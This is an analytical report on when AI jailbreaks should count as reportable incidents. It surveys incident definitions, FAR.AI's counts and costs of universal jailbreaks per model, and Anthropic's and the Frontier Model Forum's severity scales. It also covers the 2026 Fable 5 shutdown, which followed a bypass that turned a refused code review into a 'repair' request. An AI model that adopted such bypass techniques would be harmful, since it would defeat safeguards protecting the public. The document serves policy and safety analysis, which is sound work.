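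The AI Incident Database works from public documents, so the first entry would probably appear in May, as an issue. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to presume against recording an error as an incident if it stays inside testing. The same presumption applies to proof-of-concept security demonstrations, unless they involve harm from exploitation or credible near harm outside the test. Publishing the method does not change this presumption.

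The student is a harder case for the database. According to the same guide, a vulnerability becomes an incident when "attackers use the weakness", which might describe what he did. But the guide's general test requires harm or near harm, and a curious student who closes the window has caused neither. If he had been planning to poison a particular person and a supplier's refusal had stopped him, the database would have an incident in May.

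FISMA's definition is the only one of the three that could make the student's use an incident on the facts given. It may also apply five days earlier, because violations of the developer's policy are plausibly imminent once anyone can read how to defeat the classifier. But "imminent" does not specify a length of time, and the answer might depend on how many people had seen the method. The broader definition in FIPS 200 could apply in April, when the tester's success showed that the system was potentially in danger. A lawyer could still object that a dangerous answer does not put the system's own confidentiality, integrity or availability at risk.

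A fourth approach judges a bypass by its subject. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international coordination. Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons triggers immediate escalation, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm. The paper compares this with the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report any occurrence of smallpox. Under this criterion, the student's conversation could be serious enough to escalate in May. It would not meet the criterion if the student had got past the classifier for help with a minor fraud instead.

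Gomez and colleagues give three conditions that together justify acting before harm occurs: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without intervention, and no single party can see both the route to harm and the harm itself. The last condition often holds for jailbreaks. A developer can see that its model gave somebody instructions for a toxin, but not what the person did with them. A definition of an incident that requires known harm therefore depends on information the developer usually lacks.

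They also tried their criteria on ten cases. One was a vulnerability that exposed the database of a platform for AI agents. It did fairly little harm but could have done much more, so it counted as an "alert" under the framework's near-miss criterion, a level meant for sharing information or offering support. That level suits a flaw that deserves attention even though it has done little harm so far.

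### Whether a successful test is itself an event

The six stages leave out one argument for counting the discovery as an incident, which is that the tester's success on 11 April was an event, even if the gap itself is a lasting condition. A control failed at a known time, on a system the public was using, and the test left a transcript. New York's abandoned clause on the "critical failure" of controls makes most sense on this view, because "failure" can mean an occasion when something fails as well as a weakness that makes failure likely.

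The argument establishes that something happened, but that makes the discovery only an event, the lowest of NIST's three levels, which also covers a routine login attempt. An adverse event must have a negative consequence. The tester's success revealed a weakness that had existed since March, and the developer was paying to learn about such weaknesses.

Defenders of testing would go further and call the discovery a sign that the safety process was working, since developers hire people to break their safeguards expecting some attempts to succeed. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) similarly treat a case in which testers extracted sensitive information from Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent by sending it malicious instructions in an email. They cite the exploit as an example of unreliability that could lead to more incidents as people use agents more, and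 they reserve "incident" for events that cause harm.

This reply is strongest for tests before release, when the public cannot yet exploit the gap. Testing found the gap on 10 April, but the tests before the model's release on 2 March had missed it, and the public had been using the model for more than five weeks. The defenders can fairly deny that anything went wrong on the day of the discovery, but the discovery does not show that the safeguards had been adequate until then.

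Gomez and colleagues make a similar distinction. They accept that testing may reveal dangerous behaviour before deployment, but in their account the question of escalation arises when somebody observes the behaviour in production use. A bounty hunter's attack on a released model fits neither case neatly, because the system is in production but the use is a test.

### The same bypass with a different finder

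Two cases can test both arguments. Two people type the same words into the same released model on the same day, and both get accurate instructions for making a toxin. One is the tester, working under the bounty's terms. The other is a stranger who wants to poison somebody but has not decided whom. The stranger loses interest that evening and deletes the text, and neither person harms anyone.

The classifier failed in the same way both times. Under a rule based only on whether a technical control failed, the two cases must be treated alike, and a developer could not claim an exception because the finder was friendly. The argument that a successful test is itself an event is correct on this point.

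That argument cannot explain why the stranger's case is more worrying. For a few hours, a person who wanted to hurt someone had the means to begin, and he might remember enough to try again. The reply about the safety process does explain it, because the stranger got his answer outside any such process. He did not report the gap, so the developer learned nothing from him and it remained open.

One argument is therefore about whether the safeguard held, which does not depend on who was testing it, and the other is about whether the failure put anyone in danger, which depends a great deal on who found it and what they did next. A legislator studying how reliable safeguards are would collect both cases, while one studying dangerous people would collect only the stranger's.

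A third person might be an independent researcher who attacks the model without permission but means to report what she finds. She is no more dangerous than the tester, but under FISMA's definition she resembles the stranger, because she has probably broken the developer's terms without authority. Some legal systems protect this kind of good-faith research, but FISMA's definition of an incident has no exception for good intentions.

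Authorisation is still the more practical test. The three conversations would have identical transcripts, and the developer could check whether an account belonged to its bounty programme but could not see what the other two users wanted. A definition based on intent would separate the researcher from the would-be poisoner, which seems right, but the developer would often have to guess. A definition based on permission is easier to apply, although it puts these two in the same group.

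### Whether a demonstration can be a near miss

The objection to calling the tester's discovery a near miss is that a near miss needs a real course of events heading towards harm. For example, a car with faulty brakes that stops a metre short of a pedestrian has had a near miss, but a test that reveals the same fault is not one. The label might look like a reasonable compromise because it would recognise the danger without claiming that anyone suffered.

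The AI Incident Database's rules support this objection. Atherton and McGregor require a real target to have entered a chain of events that could credibly have led to harm, and they warn editors not to treat every blocked probe or proof of concept as near harm. The tester's case involved no target and nobody who meant to use the instructions. Even the stranger's case might not qualify, because he had not yet chosen a victim.

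The objection succeeds for most discovered failures. Someone who prefers the looser definition could answer that the tester's success "could have" caused harm if a different person had found the gap, but that would have been a different event. If we count what a poisoner could have done, every serious gap becomes a near miss from the day of release, because a poisoner could have found it then, and the term "near miss" adds nothing to "hazard".

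A better defence of the "near miss" label is that discovered failures, like near misses, are worth learning from. That is a reason to collect reports of them, but a regulator can do so without calling them near misses, just as it can collect crash-test results. A developer can learn as much about its classifier from a discovered jailbreak as from a narrowly averted attack. Gomez and colleagues note that international aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses, and that banking rules treat near-miss data as an input to risk management. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

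Demonstrations also differ in how closely they follow what a criminal would do. In the AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, OpenAI had switched off the bans that an ordinary attacker would have faced. The imaginary tester attacked the public product through an ordinary account, with the bans still in place, and took every step a poisoner would have needed to take to get the instructions. A poisoner would still have needed the ingredients, enough skill to follow the instructions, and a way to reach a victim.

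An authorised test can begin the course of events that a near miss requires if someone later tries to use the instructions it produced. If a thief copied them from the tester's notes and set out to poison a neighbour, but a suspicious supplier refused to sell him the ingredients, that would be a near miss even under the database's strict rules.

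## When a failure is critical: how often bypasses are found and how their severity is scored

Testers find so many ways past safeguards that lawmakers who want to hear about the serious ones need a way to identify them. New York's abandoned clause used the word "critical" for this but did not define it.

Even "failure" is hard to define, because developers expect their safeguards to miss some things. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a post in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes a proof published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, which concludes that no finite set of guardrails can hold against every possible prompt. If the proof is right, every model has a jailbreak that someone could find. It doesn't show how long finding one will take, which varies enormously in practice.

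### One layer or the whole defence

A safeguard layer fails when it lets through something the developer built it to stop, but the whole defence fails only when somebody gets the dangerous help they wanted despite every layer.

Suppose a man wants to make a toxin. He rewords his request so that the model no longer refuses, but a classifier blocks the answer, so the defence holds even though one layer has failed. If the classifier also misses the answer, only monitoring is left, and whether that is enough depends on how much help he needs. A ban the next day may stop him if he needs help with one problem after another for three weeks, but it comes too late if he needs only a single answer, because the developer cannot take back text he has copied.

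The same jailbreak can therefore defeat the whole defence for one purpose and only part of it for another. Tests seldom show how much of the defence a jailbreak defeats, because testers mostly record whether the model answered. Even after the AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, OpenAI could only infer that its monitoring would have caught a real attacker.

Developers do make claims about the whole defence. In its May 2025 report on ASL-3, a stricter standard of protection for more capable models, Anthropic listed real-time classifiers, later monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response to new jailbreaks, and then judged whether they were sufficient together. Because the plan includes a bounty and rapid response, it has worked if an outsider finds a jailbreak and Anthropic fixes it within days, even though a classifier failed. It would have failed if a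 criminal had used the jailbreak first, or if the fix had taken months.

Random misses at the rate a developer predicted are not failures. If the developer expects its classifier to miss one dangerous request in a hundred, a single miss is unsurprising. A prompt that makes the classifier miss three requests in four is a failure, even if the developer predicted that someone would eventually find one, because an attacker can use it to cause misses deliberately. The predicted rate of one in a hundred no longer applies to that attacker.

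The argument also depends on how specific the prediction was. A developer that has written only that jailbreaks will occur could call any bypass expected. If it has written that a universal jailbreak should take a skilled team at least a week to find, a tester who finds one in an afternoon proves the prediction wrong. So a predicted failure still counts when it is worse, easier to produce or more repeatable than the developer predicted.

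### How often testers succeed

The best recent counts come from FAR.AI's comparison of four flagship models, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The team assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from public sources. Because these can be combined in more than 100 million ways, the team tried a sample of 1,500 combinations on each model. It generated 1,000 of them at random, and one experienced tester put together the other 500.

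Timm and colleagues wrote 360 harmful requests that the models were meant to refuse, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half were technically specific and half plainly malicious. Testing every jailbreak on every request would have cost too much, so each was first tested on eight requests in a domain. Those that worked on at least half were then tested on 24 new requests, and those that passed that stage were tested on all 72. The team called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%).

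| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The last two costs come from FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). They are statistical lower bounds because there were no successful bypasses whose costs could be averaged. All the costs assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

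The two rows of zeros are good evidence that the safeguards resist this kind of attack. But by the method the team uses for its confidence intervals, no successes in 1,000 random attempts is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 0.4%. At that rate, several hundred thousand of the 100 million combinations could work. The team also left out adaptive attacks, which revise a prompt in response to the model's answers, because they cost much more to run. Testers have since found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, according to AI Frontiers.

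*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested adaptive attacks by having an attacker model work through 7,826 harmful requests without human help. The researchers counted a success only when at least four of five judge models agreed. They confirmed 1,315 harmful answers from Claude Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1, most within the first one or two revisions of a prompt. These are single answers across ten categories of harm and don't show that any one method works reliably, so they don't contradict FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreak in Fable 5.

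FAR.AI's counts are more likely to be too low than too high. Its automated graders missed 23.6% of the answers that human labellers judged to be successful jailbreaks, and wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the unsuccessful ones. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76%, just above the threshold for a universal jailbreak. In biology, where the graders missed 33%, it would score 67% and fall below the threshold. The misses cannot have been spread quite that evenly, because FAR.AI still found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3. But its count of zero for Grok 4.5 in biology may be too low.

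More important for a reporting rule, Timm and colleagues did not check whether the dangerous answers were correct or how much they would help anyone. Jailbreaking can make a model's answers worse, which would make some of these findings less alarming. The team cites *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that this loss disappears as models become more capable. That study used 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards, so it is closer to real attacks than earlier work that relied on academic methods. It is a reason not to count on jailbroken models giving wrong answers, but it does not show that any particular answer in FAR.AI's tests was correct.

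Human testers succeed less often when the safeguards are good. In February 2025, Anthropic ran a public challenge with eight levels, each of which required getting the model to answer a question about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics. The bug bounty company HackerOne reports in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats in a week, and one team passed every level with a universal jailbreak. The AI Security Institute instead measures how much time experts need, which it found had risen from ten minutes to more than seven hours. Both results indicate that universal jailbreaks of well-defended models are uncommon and take a lot of expert time, but that skilled people do find them.

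### What "critical" would have to leave out

If developers had to report every universal jailbreak in these domains as a critical failure, FAR.AI's tests of the four flagship models alone would have produced 697 reports, all about Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If officials had time to examine only ten of these closely, the definition of "critical" would have to exclude more than 98% of them, so being universal could not be enough to make a jailbreak critical.

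However, the raw number is higher than the number of underlying weaknesses. Timm and colleagues found that the expert's combinations relied on a small set of effective techniques and broke the same models in the same domains as the random combinations. The success rates of the two kinds of combination had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairings of the two weaker models with the five domains. Hundreds of jailbreaks may therefore come from a handful of weaknesses, and a developer could report each weakness once. Otherwise the number of reports would mostly depend on how many combinations someone had tried.

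Grouping would reduce the number of findings, but officials would still need to know which weaknesses give an attacker something worth having. FAR.AI's counts don't measure this, and no study shows what share of jailbreaks meet that standard. On these figures, though, a usable definition has to exclude well over 90% of findings, based on the consequences of a bypass as well as its reliability.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

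In the summer of 2026, Anthropic proposed a way to judge the consequences of jailbreaks, after a reported bypass had led to the shutdown of Fable 5. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) covered the draft on 3 July. Anthropic is working on it with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), it focuses on the impact of a jailbreak rather than whether one is possible.

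Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale applies only to cybersecurity. It has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. A grader determines a jailbreak's level by scoring it on four axes.

The first factor is capability gain, which is how far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available, such as vulnerability scanners and public kits for attacking software. A jailbreak gets the top score of 4 if its output matches an expert's or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences. The grader also considers reliability. If the model writes twenty attack programs and only an expert could tell which two work, the gain is smaller because the attacker still has to supply the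 expertise.

If the gain is zero, the grader stops and records CJS-0. Otherwise, the grader next scores breadth, the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works for. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero on this axis. Anthropic says breadth matters because an attacker can repeat a general technique at scale and is more likely to complete all the steps of a long attack with it.

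Ease of weaponisation measures how little effort it takes to get from knowing the technique to running an attack. It concerns skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill in hacking. A jailbreak that produced excellent attack code, but only after days of prompting by someone who knows the model well, would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponisation.

The last axis, discoverability, measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A technique gets the maximum score if it is public or obvious enough to be treated as public. It scores zero if finding it takes months of specialist work, or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential.

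A tester might find wording that makes a model write working attack code for a common type of website flaw. The gain score depends on how much better the code is than what existing kits produce. Breadth is above zero because the technique works on a whole type of flaw, but it doesn't help with other kinds of attack. Ease is high because the wording works at the first attempt, and discoverability is zero because she reports it privately. If somebody posts the wording on a forum a month later, discoverability rises to the maximum and the total goes up, although the model's behavior hasn't changed.

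The grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a provisional level. Anthropic describes its levels as roughly logarithmic, so adding points amounts to multiplying the quantities behind them. Multiplying is appropriate because these quantities compound. A technique that is twice as powerful and works on twice as many targets is roughly four times as bad. The equivalence fails at zero, because adding a zero leaves the total unchanged, while multiplying by zero would reduce the whole rating to zero. The stop rule restores the effect of multiplying by zero, but only for capability gain. That seems sensible, because a jailbreak with zero gain gives an attacker nothing new, while one with zero for discoverability can still be dangerous if someone finds it.

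Graders may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They can do so if they think the scores understate the real risk, for instance because a single output is severe enough by itself, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak becomes materially worse when combined with other known ones. This rule stops a developer from lowering an awkward result after scoring, but the developer could still score the axes too leniently.

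None of the axes measures whether the developer's monitoring would have caught the attacker. A jailbreak could reach CJS-4 because it gets expert help past the model's refusals and classifiers, even if anyone using it would be banned within an hour. The scale therefore grades how dangerous a technique is, and anyone using it to decide whether the whole defence had failed would need to add a question about the remaining layers.

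### The same jailbreak in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool used in a great many Java programs. Security teams around the world learned of it in December 2021. NIST gave it 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual way to score the severity of software flaws (Beraud, 2024, *log4shell vulnerability shook world software development*).

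In two of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, someone in December 2021 jailbreaks an AI model and gets it to find Log4Shell. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find the flaw at that time, so the jailbreak gives the attacker something valuable and receives a serious rating. In the third example, the model makes the same discovery today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell. The capability gain is therefore zero, so the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

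A company that never patched its copy of the software could still suffer a serious attack through Log4Shell today. The CVSS score measures the severity of the flaw itself, while the CJS rating measures what the jailbreak adds to an attacker's options, so Log4Shell can score 10 on CVSS even though the jailbreak rates zero on CJS.

The example also fits Anthropic's policy on what to block. Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss, while finding those that other tools can already detect counts as low-risk. So the capabilities of other tools affect both whether a request should have been blocked and how serious the bypass was.

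Anthropic prohibits any help with writing malicious software or with denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic, even if such help is easy to find elsewhere. A jailbreak that produced an ordinary flooding tool would defeat a safeguard that Anthropic means to apply in every case, but it could still be rated CJS-0. The developer would then have to report it under a law that covered failed controls, but not under one that covered only serious jailbreaks.

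### The Frontier Model Forum's version

By November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum had published its own scale, which is open for comment until 21 December. Kumari, in *Explained*, lists its four factors as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, which are Anthropic's axes under slightly different names. Like the CJS scale, it covers only cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* notes the similarity between the two documents and that Anthropic co-founded the Forum, but found no confirmation that the company contributed to the Forum's scale.

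| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Top score for capability gain | 4: expert-level output, or a large saving of experts' time, with severe consequences if misused | 3: about what the model could do with no safeguards |
| Lowest score for breadth or scope | Works on only one vulnerability | Works for one action or target and cannot be adapted |
| Lowest score for discovery | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Takes heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure |
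| Combining the scores | Add all four and convert the total into a level | Add a severity rating to a likelihood rating |
| Effect of capability gain | Zero stops the scoring | Limits the influence of the other scores in both directions |

The last row may be the most useful change. When a grader adds four scores, a jailbreak with a small capability gain can still score high by being broad, easy to use and well known. Tom's Hardware describes capability gain in the Forum's version as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. Read literally, this means that a jailbreak offering little new capability cannot be rated critical just because it is well known, and one offering a great deal cannot get the lowest rating just because it is hard to use.

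The new top score for capability gain can conflict with the score of 0. Anthropic compares the output with an expert's work, while the Forum compares the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards. A weak model whose safeguards were completely removed would match its own unprotected performance, which suggests a 3, but it might do nothing that existing tools cannot, which means a 0. The ceiling on the other scores doesn't resolve this, because both scores are for capability gain. Presumably graders should check for a 0 first, as in Anthropic's draft.

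The Forum is clearer about a score of zero for gain, which it says does not make a jailbreak harmless or let a developer ignore it. The developer should still handle the jailbreak through its ordinary policies and security ratings. The Forum also advises against relying on version 1.0 while the Forum is still collecting comments, so a regulator who wrote that version into a rule this year would be going further than the Forum recommends.

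### Objections to the scales

Both scales come from companies with products to protect. Resilient Cyber compares this to the way some software vendors keep their own vulnerability scores, and argues that an independent body should own the scale. It prefers OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance and is developing a broader score for AI vulnerabilities. The post's author discloses being a founding member of that project. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* also presents a score for jailbreak methods, based on their severity, flexibility and real-world impact.

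A shared scale is still better than private judgement, because an outsider who disagrees can point to the axis they think the developer scored too low. This helps less with capability gain, the axis that matters most, because the developer has tested its own model for months, while the finder may have seen only a few answers. Handing the scale to an independent body would not fix this unless someone outside the company also did some of the grading or could at least inspect the evidence. Bounty hunters' complaints about opaque grading suggest how outsiders see grading they cannot inspect.

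A deeper problem is that capability gain is measured against a moving baseline. The gain falls whenever similar help becomes available elsewhere, and Tom's Hardware includes AI models with fewer safeguards among the alternatives that can reduce it. FAR.AI's results show how much this could matter. If one developer releases a highly capable model that anyone can jailbreak for $58, bypassing an equally capable but better-protected model adds little for an attacker, who could use the less protected one instead. Each new poorly protected model could therefore lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks of other developers' models, even as attackers' options improve.

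Defenders of the baseline can argue convincingly that it helps a developer decide what to repair first, because it correctly describes what a fix would achieve. An attacker who loses access to one model will use another, so the developer's engineers should spend their time on jailbreaks that offer something unavailable elsewhere. The argument is less convincing for an authority that wants to know how much dangerous help is available in total, because several developers could each report no gain by citing the others' models. The authority would need to know what the grader compared the jailbreak with, and when, as Anthropic's own Log4Shell examples show.

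Neither scale covers biology, and adapting them would take more than new examples. Anthropic's draft gives most credit to jailbreaks that help experts, but much of the worry in biology is about novices, such as those in the AI Security Institute's study of virus protocols. A jailbreak that raised a novice to ordinary professional competence might score modestly on Anthropic's gain axis and still be what developers of biology safeguards fear most.

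Publicity also works differently in biology. Publishing a software flaw helps defenders as well as attackers, because defenders can then scan for it and patch it, but nobody can patch against a published method for making a toxin. One could still keep the moving baseline, on the ground that a jailbreak that gives away public information adds no danger of its own. California's law already excludes help that people can get in similar form elsewhere. But a grader would have to be careful about what counts as available, because a model that takes a method scattered across forty public papers and assembles it into clear steps still gives a novice something he did not have.

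Discoverability depends on whether a jailbreak stays secret, which the developer does not fully control. The jailbreak in the tester's private report scores zero on discoverability today, but could get the maximum score tomorrow if her notes leak. If a law required reports only at CJS-3 and above, the authority might first hear of the jailbreak when criminals could already read it. Anthropic could reply that the score should change with the facts, and that a developer can regrade at once. This works for ranking repairs, but for an early warning it would be safer to grade a secret jailbreak as if it were public.

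Keeping a jailbreak confidential protects almost nobody when others can easily find one themselves, as on Grok 4.5, where random search found a universal jailbreak in one of every sixteen attempts. Confidentiality protects more people on a model like Fable 5, where a second finder might need months. The draft scores a jailbreak known only to a trusted reporter as zero in both cases, unless the grader decides that the technique is so easy to find that it might as well be public.

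### What CVSS suggests

CVSS's designers have had much longer to settle such disputes. The system scores flaws from 0 to 10, with 7.0 to 8.9 counting as high and 9.0 to 10.0 as critical. CISO2CISO's *cvss v40 user guide* (2023), a copy of the guide to the fourth version, describes how the designers set the scores. They sorted about 15 million combinations of ratings into 270 groups, asked experts to compare examples from the groups, and used the comparisons to rank the groups by severity. Experts then chose the boundaries between the severity bands, and the designers fitted the groups in each band to the available scores.

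The jailbreak scales, by contrast, start with a formula and check it afterwards. According to Kumari, the Forum plans to try version 1.0 on different jailbreaks. It could also have experienced testers rank a few dozen real cases without seeing the scores, then compare their order with the formula's. Until the formula is checked, the difference between a "high" and a "critical" jailbreak depends on the judgement of the people who drew up the scale.

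Even a well-tested severity score can be a poor guide to action. Resilient Cyber cites research that found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone is no better than choosing at random, because attackers never target most of the flaws rated severe. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has replaced its CVSS-based repair deadlines for federal agencies with a decision method that also considers factors such as whether attackers are already using a flaw. Resilient Cyber expects jailbreak scores to have the same problem because they omit where the model is deployed. A jailbreak that is a nuisance in a shop's customer-service chatbot is an emergency in an agent that can change the settings of a power company's computers. According to Kumari, Microsoft would likewise judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the jailbreak technique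 alone.

Security teams also use a separate score, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, to estimate the probability that attackers will use a given software flaw within the next 30 days. It draws on data from companies that watch for attacks across many networks. No comparable score exists for jailbreaks, and one would be harder to build because the evidence that someone has used a jailbreak is mostly in the developer's own logs.

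## Two bypasses treated differently: Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

The US government learned of a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had to decide how serious it was before either severity scale existed. Within a day, the government issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw the model from all users for almost three weeks. In July, it let OpenAI release GPT-5.6 Sol, although British government testers had found jailbreaks of that model that look more serious than the Fable 5 jailbreak on most measures. No one has reported harmful use in either case.

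### The shutdown of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June, alongside the restricted Mythos 5. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times before the release and that the government had not objected. On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason to avoid a shutdown. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

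The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that President Trump approved the restrictions soon afterwards.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe. The Commerce Department's formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m.

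The department used export controls, which governments normally use to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers. Its directive barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

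Access came back in stages. On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July.

A US official confirmed that the directive existed, but the claim that it contained no technical detail comes from Anthropic. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same evening, said that the letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic had to work out which report the government was relying on. By 30 June it was stating as fact that the directive followed the Amazon report.

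### What the Amazon researchers found

Amazon would not confirm that it had tested the model. A spokesman told the Washington Examiner that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not share the details. The fullest outside description comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who received the report from Anthropic. She co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities and serves on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

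In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers used open-source programs with publicly known vulnerabilities and new programs in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked it to repair the code instead. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether the repairs work. Moussouris said that the report discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code.

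Anthropic describes the result slightly differently, saying that Fable 5 identified a number of vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. The two descriptions may refer to much the same output, because one way to test a repair is to attack the original flaw and check that the attack now fails. A script that does this also shows how to attack an unrepaired copy. It is unclear how much of the demonstration the model wrote and how much the researchers added by hand.

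Anthropic then checked whether weaker models could do the same. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all find the vulnerabilities described in the report. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the jailbreak as demonstrated gave an attacker no new capability, and it would get the lowest rating on the severity scale that Anthropic later proposed.

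The results come only from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in this outcome. An open letter to the Commerce Secretary gives the results some support. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals had signed the letter by 15 June, and that it listed GPT-5.5, recent Claude models and Kimi as capable of similar code reviews. But Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the Amazon report, so they could vouch for what other models can generally do but not for Anthropic's comparison.

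The comparison indicates that nothing Fable 5 produced in the report was beyond weaker models. Even if someone else replicated it, it would not show what Fable 5 would produce if the same technique were used on difficult code, where its advantage over weaker models should be greatest. The researchers had chosen known and planted flaws, and a flaw that Haiku 4.5 can exploit is not a hard one. Anthropic said the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos-level models, but test material this easy was unlikely to reveal one.

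Moussouris objected to calling the finding a bypass. She argued that defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and that a model that helps them is working as it should. This is a good argument that Anthropic's rules were too strict, but it doesn't show that the safeguard worked. Anthropic meant to stop Fable 5 from looking for many kinds of vulnerability, and the model cannot repair a flaw without first finding it. As Kahn points out, an attacker could use the same process to learn where a program is weak.

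Anthropic changed its description of the finding. On 12 June, its representatives told officials that the finding did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, according to Axios. On 30 June, the company called it a bypass that had reached one of the probably harmless behaviours it blocks as a precaution. The later description is more accurate, because one layer failed to block something Anthropic had built it to block, although on the available evidence what got through was of little use to an attacker.

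### Whether a narrow bypass justifies a recall

Officials explained their thinking mainly through unnamed sources. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos, and that any model at that level would have to go through the administration first so the government could strengthen its own defences. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic, and said the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

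These remarks could support a strong case. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards added, so the public's protection depends on those safeguards. Two days after the release, officials heard that a change in wording had bypassed one of them. The officials could not know what a hostile intelligence service might achieve with a month of trying.

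Suspending the model unnecessarily would also have been easier to reverse than leaving a large gap open. Users would have lost the model for a while, but attackers might have used the gap to get into systems that run hospitals or power stations, and no later order could have undone that. Officials had first asked for a voluntary withdrawal.

Anthropic answered that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be cause for recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that narrow ones exist for every safeguard in the industry. A government that recalled a model whenever someone found a narrow jailbreak would have to recall every model, and developers could release nothing new. Under Anthropic's defence-in-depth plan, which allows for such failures, the right response to the Amazon report was to improve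 the classifier while people kept using the model.

The government was worried about capabilities above a certain bar, but in Anthropic's tests the jailbreak unlocked none of them. Models that officials considered safe enough to leave alone could do the same work. An official could reply that the standard would apply only to models at the level of Mythos, which would exempt most of the industry. That would answer the claim about every release, at least until other developers caught up, which Moussouris expected within months. It would still not explain this recall.

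The government could still argue that any gap in the safeguards of such a powerful model is an emergency, regardless of what has gotten through it so far. If it did, Anthropic's objection would again apply in full to the most capable models, because they all have such gaps.

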